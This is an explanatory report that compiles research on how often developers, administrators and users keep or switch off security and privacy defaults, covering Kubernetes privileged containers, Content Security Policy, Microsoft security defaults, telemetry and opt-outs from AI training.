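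Containers are not privileged by default, so each use of this line is an opt-out. Three peer-reviewed studies counted how often developers use it. In *Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests*, Rahman, Shamim and colleagues manually read 1,796 manifests from 38 open-source projects. Shamim and colleagues manually read a random sample of files from open-source projects and from one company. In *Dynamic Application Security Testing for Kubernetes Deployment* (2025), the same three researchers ran scanners on another company's production cluster.

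| What the researchers examined | Total | Privileged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source manifests (Rahman and colleagues) | 1,796 | 9 | 0.5% |
| Open-source configuration files (Shamim and colleagues) | 356 | 8 | 2.2% |
| One company's configuration files (Shamim and colleagues) | 188 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Resources in one live cluster (Shamim and colleagues) | 2,421 | 6 | 0.2% |

These shares somewhat understate the opt-out rates, because many manifests and resources do not describe containers. They may instead hold stored settings or network rules, and the default does not apply to those. In the live cluster, the scanner Trivy also flagged 233 cases of containers that could run as root. If each was a separate workload, the cluster had at least 233 workloads, and no more than 2.6% of them were privileged.

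*On Prescription or Off Prescription?* reports 9.41% for privileged containers in open-source files, but this is 8 of the 85 files that broke at least one recommendation, not a share of all the files. Its abstract says 18.0% of the company's files broke at least one, while the counts in the paper are 178 of 188, or 95%. The counts are more believable, since 156 of the company's files broke the same recommendation, about separating workloads.

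Some containers need these powers. Shamim and colleagues give two examples, a driver that connects storage to the cluster and a plugin that manages its network, which both have to change things on the host. Many clusters run components like these, so the share of clusters with at least one privileged container is probably far higher than the share of files with one. The live cluster had six privileged cases on five worker machines.

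Other container protections are opt-in, and the figures for them look much worse. Kubernetes lets a container run as root, and lets its processes gain further privileges, unless the manifest forbids it. In the live cluster, Trivy flagged 173 cases where the manifest did not forbid gaining privileges. Kubernetes also leaves a container with its default capabilities unless the developer drops them, as security guides recommend. Liu and colleagues examined 150 open-source projects that configure containers and found that 112 (74.67%) did not set capabilities anywhere, while 29 (19.33%) dropped them all in at least one manifest. A project counts among the 29 even if it did this for only one container out of twenty, so the real use of this protection is lower.

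The 74.67% is the share of projects that did not configure an opt-in protection. Only 38 projects configured it, and 29 of those used the strictest option. Android developers who wrote their own network configuration mostly weakened the default, but in Kubernetes the default capabilities are already loose, and developers who set capabilities are often following a security guide. Liu and colleagues also built a tool that analyzes a program's source code to determine which capabilities it needs. Across ten projects, it removed 55% of the capabilities on average, which suggests that most containers with default settings have capabilities they never use.

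Open-source manifests may be a poor guide to what companies run. Some are examples that nobody deploys, and administrators may edit the rest before use. The live cluster avoids this problem, but it belonged to one company that was already looking for security tools.

### Android phones, where SELinux has no switch

Android has also enforced SELinux throughout the system since version 5.0, released in 2014. Google's compatibility requirements require manufacturers to ship phones in enforcing mode, with no process left permissive. Manufacturers can add rules for their own hardware, but Google's tests check that they have kept the core restrictions. App developers have no setting comparable to `privileged: true`, so if SELinux blocks an app's action, the developer has to change the app. A phone's owner can get around the rules only by taking control of the system software, which on most phones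 means unlocking the bootloader and erasing the data.

The opt-out rate among app developers is therefore zero, whatever they would have preferred. When Android gave many of the same developers a one-line way to re-allow HTTP, they used it in 45.7% of the apps under that default. However, the two protections differ in how much they get in the way. Android apps reach the system through a common set of interfaces, so Google can write one policy that suits nearly all of them and test it before a phone goes on sale. A Linux server may run almost anything, including old or custom software that its policy writers have never seen. Peltier kept SELinux from enforcing on one or two servers because they ran old code that would have taken months to understand.

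## How well do websites use Content Security Policy, which is off by default?

Content Security Policy (CSP) protects a site only if its developers write a policy, whereas Android enforces SELinux whatever app developers want. Researchers can therefore measure CSP's adoption (the share of sites that have a policy) and dilution (the share of policies with an option that removes most of the protection), but not an opt-out rate.

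### How a policy controls scripts

CSP is mainly a defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code into a page that other people will open. For example, if a shop displays customer reviews without removing code from them, an attacker can post a review that contains a script. Every reader's browser then runs the script as if it were the shop's own, and it can take over the reader's login session or place orders.

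The shop's server can send a policy along with each page:

```
script-src 'self' https://cdn.example.com;
img-src *;
frame-ancestors 'none';
```

The `script-src` line lets the browser run scripts only from the shop's own address (`'self'`) and cdn.example.com. The `img-src` line allows images from any address. The `frame-ancestors` line stops other sites from displaying the page inside their own, which attackers do to trick people into clicking hidden buttons.

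Any `script-src` line also stops the browser from running inline code, which is code written into the page itself instead of a separate file. This blocks the script in the attacker's review. But many sites have inline code of their own, including event handlers, which are instructions attached to a page element such as a button. Adding `'unsafe-inline'` to the line lets all of this code run again, along with the attacker's script, because the browser cannot tell who wrote each piece.

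Since its second version, CSP has offered two safer ways to allow inline scripts than `'unsafe-inline'`. A nonce is a random value that the server generates for each page load and attaches to its own scripts, so an attacker cannot guess it. A hash is a fingerprint of one exact script. When a policy includes either, modern browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'`, so developers can leave it in to support older browsers. A count of policies with `'unsafe-inline'` therefore includes some that still block injected inline scripts.

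### About a fifth of sites have a policy

HTTP Archive, which crawls millions of websites, publishes a yearly survey called the Web Almanac. The 2025 edition's *Security* chapter reports that 21.9% of sites had a Content Security Policy (CSP), up from 18.5% in 2024. CentralCSP, which sells CSP tools, measured 22.0% in its own scan of domains.

The newest large count is Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, based on founder Scott Helme's daily crawl of the million most popular sites. On 13 June 2026, 819,002 sites responded and 170,057 of them (20.8%) had a Content Security Policy (CSP), up from about 1,400 in 2016. Report URI sells CSP monitoring, so it has an interest in stressing how weak the policies are, but it also publishes the raw data.

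Most of these policies don't restrict which scripts can run. HTTP Archive lists the six most common policies on mobile pages. Five of them, making up 54% of all policies, only control framing or deal with unencrypted content. The other, at 12%, limits how scripts can insert text into a page but not which scripts can run. So at most about a third of policies can contain a `script-src` line.

The same chapter reports `'unsafe-inline'` on 92% of websites. This must mean 92% of the sites whose policies restrict scripts, since two thirds of all policies do not contain the option. About 20% of these sites use nonces, which cancel `'unsafe-inline'` in modern browsers. Only 8% lack `'unsafe-inline'`, so at least 12% must have both, and between 72% and 80% are open to injected inline code.

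By a rough estimate from these figures, around 2% of all sites have a policy that would stop the script in the shop's review. If a third of policies restrict scripts, about 7.5% of sites have a policy that does. At most 28% of those either leave out `'unsafe-inline'` or cancel it with a nonce. The 2% estimate would be slightly higher if some sites rely on hashes.

Report URI gives a much lower dilution rate of 46.8%, mainly because it divides by all policies, including those that set no rules for scripts. Its count also does not separate the use of `'unsafe-inline'` for scripts from its use for styling.

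### Ten years of diluted policies

Dilution was already this common in 2016, when Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google published *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* They searched a company index of about 106 billion web addresses and found policies on 3.7% of the addresses but only 0.16% of the hostnames, or 1.66 million. About a million of those hostnames belonged to five e-commerce applications. To keep a few platforms from dominating the results, the researchers counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011.

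Of the policies studied, 22,425 were in force and restricted scripts or plug-ins. The researchers checked each one for known bypasses and found them in 94.7%. The most common weakness was `'unsafe-inline'` without a nonce, which appeared in 87.6% of the policies. Only 2,437 avoided the obvious mistakes, and the researchers could still bypass 51% of those, mostly because of the domains the policies allowed.

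Trusting a domain is risky because some domains serve almost any script on request. A JSONP endpoint, for example, is a web address that wraps data in a script and lets the caller name the function the script runs. An attacker who can inject a link to such an address can put code in place of the function name, and the browser accepts the script because it comes from a trusted domain. Of the 15 domains that developers most often trusted for scripts, 14 had unsafe addresses of this or a similar kind. The median policy trusted 12 domains, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. They concluded that developers should use nonces instead of lists of domains.

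The 94.7% is the share of policies that would fail if an attacker found a way to inject code. It does not show how many sites had such a flaw. CSP is a second line of defence, and a site that cleans its reviews properly may never need it.

In *Complex Security Policy?* (2020), Roth, Barron and colleagues used Internet Archive copies to track 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. By December 2018, 1,032 of the sites enforced a policy. Only 421 of those policies tried to restrict scripts, and 378 of those (90%) included `'unsafe-inline'` with no nonce or hash to cancel it.

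| Source | Sites with a policy | Policies with `'unsafe-inline'` |
|---|---|---|
| Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016 | 0.16% of hostnames | 87.6% of distinct policies against injected scripts, without a nonce |
| Roth and colleagues, end of 2018 | 10.3% of 10,000 popular sites | 90% of those restricting scripts, without a nonce or hash |
| HTTP Archive, 2025 | 21.9% of sites | 92% of those restricting scripts, with or without a nonce |
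| Report URI, June 2026 | 20.8% of popular sites that responded | 46.8% of all policies |

The first three dilution rates look almost the same, but websites have probably improved somewhat, since only 5% of script-restricting policies used nonces in 2018.

### Sites that tried and gave up

In CSP's report-only mode, the browser reports to the developer what a policy would have blocked but blocks nothing. Roth and colleagues found 449 sites that had used this mode to test restrictions on content. Of these, 130 (29%) went on to enforce such restrictions, 86 enforced a policy only for other purposes, such as encryption, and 233 never enforced any policy. The paper's introduction gives 251 for the last group, but only 233 brings the total to 449.

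Airbnb did not settle on a limited list of script sources until March 2018, more than three years after it began testing a policy with 17 permitted sources in November 2014. When it enforced a policy in May 2015, it accepted scripts from any encrypted address, and it still switched that policy off for two weeks. Over the next two and a half years, Airbnb changed the policy 222 times just to keep the hashes of its inline scripts up to date.

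Lists of trusted domains can also contain mistakes. Fifty of the 373 sites with such a list (13%) had at some point trusted a domain that was unregistered or mistyped, or that pointed to a private network address. An attacker could have registered some of these domains and served scripts from them.

To find out why 467 sites never removed their insecure options, the researchers examined the sites' start pages. They found inline scripts on 97% and event handlers, which a nonce cannot authorise, on 68%. Google's instructions for tracking clicks with Analytics had recommended event handlers. Only 40 sites had a sound policy at the end of the study. Sixteen of those were adult sites with identical source lists and start dates a week or two apart, so a single operator probably ran all of them.

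### Twelve developers write a policy

Counts of policies don't show what developers were thinking when they wrote them. For *12 Angry Developers*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 web developers who had worked with CSP, then watched them write a policy. Most were recruited through OWASP, a web security organisation, and most were in Europe, mainly Germany. Half had no formal security background.

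Each interview lasted about 45 minutes. The developers drew a cross-site scripting attack of their choice and marked where CSP would stop it. Two wrongly thought that the server, rather than the browser, enforces the policy. The developers then had another 45 minutes to protect a small note-taking website in Python, JavaScript or PHP. The researchers had deliberately given the site inline scripts, event handlers and third-party code. The developers could look up anything and talked through their decisions as they worked.

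Inline scripts caused the least trouble. Seven developers moved them into separate files and three used nonces. They then found that event handlers needed a different solution. One tried to attach a nonce to an event handler and reported that "it does not accept a nonce". Four considered hashes but were deterred because hashes work for event handlers only with the additional `'unsafe-hashes'` option, which browsers did not support consistently. One concluded that `'unsafe-inline'` was the only solution.

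Ten of the 12 developers allowed a third party's whole domain, which Weichselbaum and colleagues had shown to be unsafe. None used a nonce for third-party scripts, although it was the easiest and safest choice. This was partly because the websites they consulted presented nonces as a solution for inline code only. Tools that generate a policy automatically didn't help, because they either added `'unsafe-inline'` or broke the inline code.

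In the interviews, four developers complained that outside services such as advertising, or libraries such as Angular, had forced them to loosen a policy that their own code satisfied. Six said that their site's framework could prevent a strict policy, sometimes because of a single plug-in. Android developers had a similar problem with advertising libraries whose setup instructions included allowing unencrypted traffic.

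Ten developers blamed a lack of time or money for missing or weak policies, making it the most widely shared obstacle. One warned that "it's very easy to break your site with CSP" and gave the example of forgetting to allow a payment service that loads on only one page.

Twelve volunteers are too few to show how common each obstacle is. They also knew more about CSP than most web developers, so a typical developer would probably have found the task harder. Still, site operators had told Roth and colleagues much the same in an earlier study. Of the 31 who already knew about CSP, 23 said their site would not work straight away with a reasonably secure policy, and two said it would.

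### When someone else sets the default

Adoption is far higher where a platform writes the policy for its customers. HTTP Archive found policies on 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder and on nearly all LiveJournal blogs. Those customers probably never thought about CSP. These figures don't measure how strict the policies are, and a platform can spread a weak policy as easily as a strong one. When Weichselbaum and colleagues counted hostnames instead of distinct policies, the share whose policy gave no protection against injected scripts rose to 99.3%.

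A strict default can also backfire. In *Warn if Secure or How to Deal with Security by Default*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) gave 30 students a web framework that enforced a policy by default. The students had to embed a Google map, which meant loading content from another site. The researchers concluded that the default had benefits but could weaken security unless developers were also clearly informed about it.

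Browser makers can change defaults for more websites than any platform can. Until 2020, browsers usually attached a site's cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a visitor logged in, even to requests triggered by another site. A malicious page could therefore submit a form to a visitor's bank, and the bank would treat it as coming from the logged-in customer. In 2020 Google changed Chrome to treat any cookie without a `SameSite` label as `SameSite=Lax`. Chrome still sends such a cookie when a visitor follows a link to the site, but not when another site submits a form to it or loads it in a frame.

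A developer who needs the old behaviour for a cookie has to label that cookie `SameSite=None` and restrict it to encrypted connections. The number of cookies labelled this way would be a poor measure of carelessness, because advertising networks, embedded payment forms and shared login services need cookies that work across sites. Calculating an opt-out rate would also require counting the unlabelled cookies that the default now protects.

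Chrome's change covered every unlabelled cookie, even on sites that nobody had updated for years, whereas Android's block on unencrypted traffic applied to an app only when its developer targeted a newer version. Most sites that set cookies get the basic optional protections right, according to Report URI, but very few use the strongest ones. Developers can make the browser apply stricter rules to a cookie, for free, by starting its name with `__Host-` or `__Secure-`. Report URI found 314,878 sites that set cookies, of which 802 used `__Host-` and 1,913 used `__Secure-`, less than 1% in total.

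The `SameSite` default protects only people whose browsers apply it, and it does nothing against injected scripts. Browser makers could also ban inline scripts on every site, but a great many sites would stop working. A cookie default breaks only the sites that depend on cross-site cookies, and each of them can fix the problem by relabelling a few cookies. A ban on inline scripts would require developers to rewrite pages, often including code that someone else wrote.

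## How much does the default itself decide? Telemetry and login protection

Certificate checks are on by default and Content Security Policy is not, but they also guard against different attacks and take different amounts of work, so comparing their rates cannot isolate the effect of the default. A better test is a feature that one company first offered off by default and later turned on by default. Microsoft did this with multi-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app.

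### Microsoft's security defaults

Microsoft runs the login system for millions of organisations, whose administrators decide how people log in. For years, administrators could choose to turn on multi-factor login. Microsoft reported that only 0.7% of monthly users had it in 2017, a generous count that included logins confirmed through other companies' products. In 2018 Microsoft made the feature free for every customer, but a year later the share was only 1.8%, so price had evidently not been the main obstacle.

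In October 2019 Microsoft introduced security defaults, a group of settings that are on in new tenants. Every user has to register a second factor, and the system asks for it mostly when someone logs in from a new device or app. The settings also block older login methods that cannot handle a second factor. Administrators can turn off the whole group with one switch.

*Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) reports that in the first eleven weeks Microsoft turned on security defaults in more than 60,000 new tenants, and "only a few hundred" organisations opted out. If a few hundred means between 200 and 900, the opt-out rate was between 0.3% and 1.5%. Most of those organisations switched to Conditional Access, a Microsoft product that lets administrators write their own login rules, so the share that gave up the protection altogether was smaller.

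The rate was higher a few years later. Microsoft's post, which appears to date from 2023, reports that more than 80% of new tenants leave security defaults on, so fewer than 20% had turned them off. Organisations that had outgrown the basic settings probably account for part of the increase. An organisation has to turn off security defaults before it can use Conditional Access to set stricter rules of its own, and Microsoft tells customers with premium licences that security defaults are probably not right for them. Microsoft has not published how many of the tenants that opted out moved to Conditional Access, so 20% is an upper limit on the share that dropped the protection.

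Counting tenants also overstates the default's influence, because security defaults apply to trial tenants too. A tenant that someone opened to try a product and then abandoned will keep its settings indefinitely.

Microsoft began extending security defaults to older tenants in 2022. It planned to start with organisations that had never used security defaults or Conditional Access and had no active users of the older login methods (Weinert, 2022, *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*). When administrators logged in, a prompt let them accept the settings, postpone them for up to 14 days or refuse them. More than 94% of the older tenants that received the settings have kept them. But the opt-out rate of under 6% comes from tenants that Microsoft picked because their administrators had never changed a security setting, and it is unclear whether it includes those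 who refused at the prompt.

Across all of Microsoft's business users, multi-factor login rose to more than 25% and then to just over 37%, partly because many people began working from home during the pandemic. Microsoft attributes more than half of the current use to security defaults. That would be at least 18% of users, or ten times the 1.8% who had the feature when it was free but optional. The starting point is uncertain, however. Weinert wrote in 2020 that about 9% of business users ever logged in with a second factor, by "the most optimistic measurement". That figure may be higher than 1.8% because it includes anyone who had ever done so, while the 1.8% includes only people who did so within a month. Use has grown about fourfold from 9%, or about twentyfold from 1.8%.

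### Fewer break-ins, compared with whom?

Microsoft has published the same estimate of the benefit of security defaults with two different comparison groups. Weinert wrote in 2022 that organisations with security defaults suffered 80% less account compromise (takeover by attackers) than "the overall tenant population", which includes the organisations with security defaults. Microsoft's later post compares them with tenants that do not have security defaults, some of which have no protection and some of which use Conditional Access.

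Neither comparison follows the same organisations before and after the change. Tenants with security defaults tend to be newer and smaller than others, and attackers may treat them differently. Microsoft also does not state whether it counted compromised accounts or compromised tenants. An organisation that switches security defaults on may therefore not have 80% fewer break-ins.

Better evidence comes from Microsoft's consumer accounts, such as those for Outlook.com and Xbox. In 2013 Microsoft began requiring every account holder to register a second factor within 60 days, after which it blocks the account until they do. Microsoft reports that account hacking fell by more than 80% and that customer retention improved, although some of its teams had expected users to hate the requirement. Because everyone had to comply, the protected group was not limited to careful users who chose protection,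 but other things may have changed over the same years.

Some users could also log in with only a password when their tenant had security defaults on, because each user could postpone registering for up to 14 days. Gupta (2024), in *Update to security defaults*, announced that Microsoft would remove this option for new tenants on 2 December 2024 and for existing ones from January 2025. An opt-out rate calculated by tenant would not have included users still within those 14 days.

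Microsoft is now changing which second factor people use. Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* reports that from 1 September 2026 Microsoft planned to enable passkeys, login keys that resist fake login pages, for everyone who relied on text messages or phone calls. Microsoft plans to stop delivering those messages and calls by 1 February 2027. It says organisations that still need them will have to arrange delivery through an outside telecom company, which takes much more effort than changing a setting.

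### Firefox with reporting off and on

Telemetry allows a similar comparison, without the complication that multi-factor login makes people do extra work. Mozilla added telemetry to its Firefox browser in 2011. According to Mozilla's history of its data collection, telemetry was at first on by default only in two early test versions, Nightly and Aurora, and off by default in the later beta version and the public release.

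In 2013 Mozilla staff used the Firefox Health Report, a separate reporting system, to check how many installations had telemetry on, and posted the results in taras.mozilla's bug report *Track telemetry uptake on beta + release once the new FHR UI goes in*. Telemetry was on in 88.0% of nightly installations and 6.2% of beta ones. In a second check that November, it was on in 90.9% of active nightly installations and 88.1% of aurora ones. The opt-out rate in the test versions where reporting was on by default was therefore between 9% and 12%.

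If nightly and beta users had the same attitudes, about 6% would turn telemetry on if it were off by default, about 12% would turn it off if it were on, and 82% would keep either default. But nightly users have volunteered to run unfinished software, so they may be more willing than others to help Mozilla, and also quicker to change a setting they dislike. Still, the two groups' attitudes would have to differ enormously to explain a gap between 6% and 88% in the share with telemetry on.

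Mozilla switched telemetry on by default in the public release in 2015. The release had far more users than the test versions, and a count from before and after the change would have been the best evidence available on telemetry defaults, but three years later Mozilla still did not know how many people had opted out.

### What happens when the software asks

Some software avoids deciding for the user and asks a question during installation. The answers depend on how the question is put.

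Home Assistant, a program for controlling smart-home devices, keeps its analytics off unless the user agrees. It asks new users during setup and has never prompted existing ones. Home Assistant's *100,000 installations in analytics!* (2021) announced that 100,000 had agreed within about seven months, and estimated that there were four to five times as many installations in all. That means between 17% and 25% had opted in, depending on how one reads the estimate. The total is a guess because the program reports an installation only if the user agrees.

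In 2018, Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, began asking users at their first login after installation whether to send a description of their hardware and settings. Ubuntu's *A first look at desktop metrics* gave an "opt in rate" of 67%. But the screen had sharing already selected, as It's FOSS's *Ubuntu Data Collection Report is Out! Read the Interesting Facts* pointed out, so users who clicked through without reading it sent the data. The 67% is therefore the share who did not object, and the opt-out rate was 33%. It's FOSS also noted that Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, had not disclosed how many people the figure covered.

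A third of Ubuntu's users refused telemetry, against about a tenth of Firefox's nightly users. Ubuntu showed everyone the choice, whereas Firefox users had to find it in the settings. Some people who keep a default have never seen it, and a few of them will choose differently when shown it. But asking people is not always enough to get them to change a default. Only 6.2% of Firefox's beta users had telemetry on in 2013, though most had probably seen an earlier pop-up, which one participant in the bug report called "super aggressive", inviting them to turn it on.

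The developers of Go, Google's programming language, argued about this choice in public. Cox (2023), in *Go and telemetry*, proposed a design that was on by default, partly because "the vast majority of users do not change any default settings". One developer replied that he liked the approach but that "opt out is a non-starter". Two weeks later Cox changed the design to opt-in. In *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (2023), he wrote that he would be "happy to get 10% and thrilled to get 20%" of users, and that he had heard of typical opt-in rates as low as a few percent. No measured opt-in rate for Go is available to compare with these figures.

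Cox also worked out how often each participating computer would have to report after the change. Go needed about 16,000 reports a week for figures accurate to within one percentage point. With a million computers taking part, each would have to report less than once a year, and with 100,000, about every month and a half. The sample would also lean towards people who read the project's blog, answer its surveys or use the VS Code editor, because the project planned to ask for volunteers there.

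### Why nobody knows how many people refuse

Someone who turns telemetry off stops sending the data that would show they had done so. Mozilla (2018) believed that a large majority of Firefox users sent telemetry but admitted it had "no way of measuring this". Some companies also install Firefox with telemetry already off, so a missing report need not reflect the user's decision.

Mozilla could have subtracted the number of installations that sent telemetry from the total, which it estimated from Firefox's requests for a list of unsafe add-ons. But subtraction would count every lost report as a refusal, and many reports may have been lost. When Mozilla's staff used this estimate of the total in 2013, they found that about 0.92% of beta installations had sent telemetry reports, while the setting was on in 6.2%. The two figures came from different versions and methods, but one participant suspected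 that Mozilla was "losing a lot of data somewhere".

In 2018 Mozilla tried to count the Firefox users who had turned telemetry off by sending 1% of all users an add-on that reported the browser version, the operating system and whether telemetry was on. The add-on had to contact Mozilla even from the computers of people who had refused telemetry. Brinkmann (2018), in *Mozilla wants to estimate Firefox's Telemetry-off population*, described the complaints that followed. Users could block the count only through a hidden setting, which Mozilla had mentioned on its bug tracker but not in its announcement. According to Mozilla's *"coverage" ping* documentation, the count ignores the ordinary telemetry setting and runs once for each user profile. Mozilla does not appear to have published the result.

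Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs and Linux computers, sends usage data by default after notifying the user and offering a way to refuse. Homebrew (2026) recorded 24,049,001 events, such as installations, in the month to 30 November 2026. One busy user can produce hundreds of events, and the total doesn't show how many people refused. MacPorts, a similar tool, collects data only from users who opt in, and it did not invite them to do so. Schmidt (2016), in *Some Homebrew commands send data to Google Analytics vs. port mpstats*, called the number who had found the setting "minuscule" and thought the lack of data was probably hurting the project. In April 2026 GitHub (2026) followed Homebrew's approach by turning on telemetry by default in its command-line tool. Neither Homebrew nor GitHub published a refusal rate.

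### Chats that train AI models

Several companies train new models on people's chatbot conversations unless the user opts out. Opting out usually doesn't remove any features, so the opt-out rate would show how many people mind enough to look for the setting. No company appears to have published its rate.

OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* explains that sharing chats for model training is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts and off for business accounts and the API. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's and Meta's privacy policies gave no clear way to opt out.

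Until 2025, Anthropic trained Claude on users' conversations only if they explicitly agreed. It then changed the default, and may now do so unless they turn the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model*). Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up window, and after 8 October 2025 they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. Anthropic therefore probably knows what share of the same users agreed under each arrangement, which would be a better comparison than any of the Firefox figures.

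The only available rate of opting out of model training comes from a survey of 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) asked them which steps they had taken to protect their privacy. Recruitment materials did not mention privacy, to avoid attracting people who cared about it. About 15 people, or 7%, said they had opted out, and with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. The respondents used different chatbots with different defaults, so 7% is not the opt-out rate for any one of them. Many also misunderstood what opting out does. Some believed that a company could remove their information from a model it had already trained, but OpenAI's setting, for one, applies only to new conversations.

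### Three and a half million websites

A much larger comparison concerns website owners who do not want AI companies to train on their pages. They can say so in robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site automated visitors should avoid. For many owners, the company that hosts their site or online shop writes this file.

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal*, crawled 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and worked out who had written each objection to AI training. When a hosting company included the objection by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it. When a company such as Cloudflare or Squarespace offered it as an option, at most 2.1% of its sites had it.

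The default also affects national figures. Only 0.70% of German sites objected to AI training, compared with 3.82% of Czech ones, but controlling for each site's platform removes most of the difference. Platforms and hosting companies had set 78% of the Czech objections. The fivefold gap mostly reflects a decision by one e-commerce company, Shoptet, rather than greater worry about AI among Czech site owners.

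Lawenda's analysis cannot prove that the default caused the gap, because owners who choose Shoptet may differ from those who choose Squarespace. It agrees with older behavioural research, including a 2003 study by Johnson and Goldstein, which Lawenda cites as finding that defaults strongly influence choices. The three cases where a feature was on for some people and off for others give similar results.

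| Feature | In use when off by default | In use when on by default |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login (Microsoft) | 1.8% of monthly users | More than 80% of new tenants |
| Telemetry in Firefox test versions, 2013 | 6.2% of beta installations | 88.0% of nightly installations |
| Objection to AI training (Lawenda) | At most 2.1% of a vendor's sites | 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites |

If the people in the two columns were alike, the difference between the columns would be the share who keep whatever setting they are given. That difference is at least 78 percentage points for multi-factor login, 82 for telemetry and between 58 and 93 for the AI objection. The figures are rough, especially for Microsoft, where one column counts users and the other counts organisations, but only a very large bias would bring any of them below 50 points.

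The same inertia does not keep every default on. App Transport Security, which could stop an app's advertisements from loading, was off in about two thirds of the iPhone apps that Wandera examined. Telemetry does not break anything, and the one in ten Firefox testers who turned it off did so because they preferred not to send the data. There is no reason to expect a similar rate for a protection that stops someone's software from working.

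## Why do developers switch protections off?

Scans find disabled certificate checks, but they rarely reveal whether the developer meant to disable the check, forgot about it or pasted it in without understanding it. To learn that, researchers have to ask. Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, interviewed people whose apps had accepted forged certificates. (SSL is the older name for TLS.)

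### What the developers of vulnerable apps said

The researchers had examined 100 Android and 150 iPhone apps in detail and found 82 that were open to interception. They emailed the 78 developers responsible. Thirty-nine replied, and 14 of them agreed to an interview. Many of the other 25 cited constraints from their legal departments.

Five of the 14 developers had used test servers with self-signed certificates. To get past the errors, they wrote code that accepted every certificate, or copied it from a forum, and then forgot to remove it before release. Once the researchers explained the danger, three of the five wanted to fix it as soon as possible. The other two did not see a problem. One had recorded the app's traffic with Wireshark, a network analysis tool, and found only encrypted data. That test could not show whether the app had encrypted the data for the right server.

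Other developers had deliberately accepted all certificates in their released apps without knowing the risk. One used a self-signed certificate because certificates from a recognised authority "cost a lot", and found code on a forum that made it work. That reason has weakened since 2015, when the non-profit authority Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates. Another company added a check of the server's name after the researchers' warning but still accepted any self-signed certificate. Anyone can put any name on a self-signed certificate, so an attacker could still pass the new check.

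Some iPhone developers had not switched the check off themselves. One relied on MKNetworkKit, a popular networking library that left the check off by default. Another used Titanium, which turns web code into phone apps and disabled the check in the iPhone versions.

Only one of the 14 developers interviewed thought insecure connections should not be taken too seriously. Ten accepted the researchers' help, and seven of those later added pinning, which is stricter than the default. Fahl and colleagues concluded that most of the insecure connections were unintentional. But the developers were talking to the researchers who had caught them, so they had a reason to claim ignorance.

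Three months after the warnings, 51 of the 78 developers had not fixed their apps, 21 had, and six apps were no longer available. The paper's figure of 73.1% unfixed includes the six missing apps, and without them it is 71%. Nine of the 14 interviewed developers fixed their apps (64%), compared with 12 of the other 64 (19%). The interviews may have helped, or the developers who agreed to talk may already have cared more. The researchers had emailed all the developers about the flaw, so lack of knowledge cannot explain every unfixed app, although those who never replied may not have read the email.

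### How administrators fix a denied request

Administrators face a similar choice when software refuses a request it should have allowed. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined how they respond. According to Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of access-denied cases. This figure covers more than disabled protections, since a fix can grant too much access without turning anything off.

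The 2017 study attributes many of these mistakes to trial and error. The error messages did not give administrators enough information to find the cause, so they loosened one setting after another until the error went away. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) also names uninformative logs as a primary reason administrators grant too much access.

Shen and colleagues describe a web server that cannot open a page because it lacks permission to pass through one of the folders above it. The safe fix is to grant the server only that permission on only that folder, but the administrator may not know which folder is causing the problem. A common forum answer is to use `chmod` to set permissions to 777 from the home directory down, which lets every user on the machine read, change and run everything there. In another case, the most popular answer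 was to disable the web server's access control completely. Either answer removes the error, and the administrator is unlikely to hear about the mistake because users report requests that fail but rarely notice when they have too much access.

Shen and colleagues gave 11 professionals and 9 graduate students five real access problems to solve. Without help, 44.0% of their fixes were insecure. With a tool that listed the possible changes and showed who would gain access under each, the share fell to 2.0%, and diagnosis took 62.0% less time. The researchers were testing their own tool, and the participants were not under pressure from customers. Still, the large drop suggests that many administrators choose an insecure fix because they do not see the secure one.

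Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018) surveyed 221 people who run computer systems for *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*. Most had seen misconfigurations that they blamed partly on a lack of knowledge (78.73%), one person having sole responsibility (76.92%) or too little quality assurance (73.30%). These are the opinions of volunteers, and the mistakes included late updates and weak passwords as well as loosened settings, so the survey doesn't measure how often these conditions lead someone to switch off a protection. One administrator the researchers interviewed said that with a new system, "getting it working is usually more important" than finding the switches that make it secure.

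### Copied code

Fahl and colleagues also searched Stack Overflow for advice on making apps accept all certificates. Most answers explained how to turn off certificate checks but didn't mention the risk, and the discussions had more than 30,000 views. When they searched for pinning, they found three discussions with fewer than 600 views.

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* measured how often security-related code from Stack Overflow ends up in Android apps. The researchers trained a classifier to judge whether each snippet was secure, then searched 1.3 million apps for matches. They found snippets from the site in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps, nearly 200,000, contained at least one insecure snippet.

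A match doesn't prove that the app's own developer copied the code, since it could have come with a library. "Insecure" also covers more than disabled certificate checks, and the 97.9% does not show that copied code is worse than code developers write themselves. Fahl and colleagues found 3,464 custom routines for checking certificates in 13,500 Android apps. Of these, 3,098 accepted every certificate and another 263 checked only the expiry date, so 97.0% gave no real protection. Only 71 made the check stricter. Some of these routines were surely copied too, but the two figures together suggest that people who look for certificate code, on forums or elsewhere, mostly want the error to stop.

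Companies also publish unsafe examples. Google's AdMob once gave website owners sample code with the certificate check turned off.

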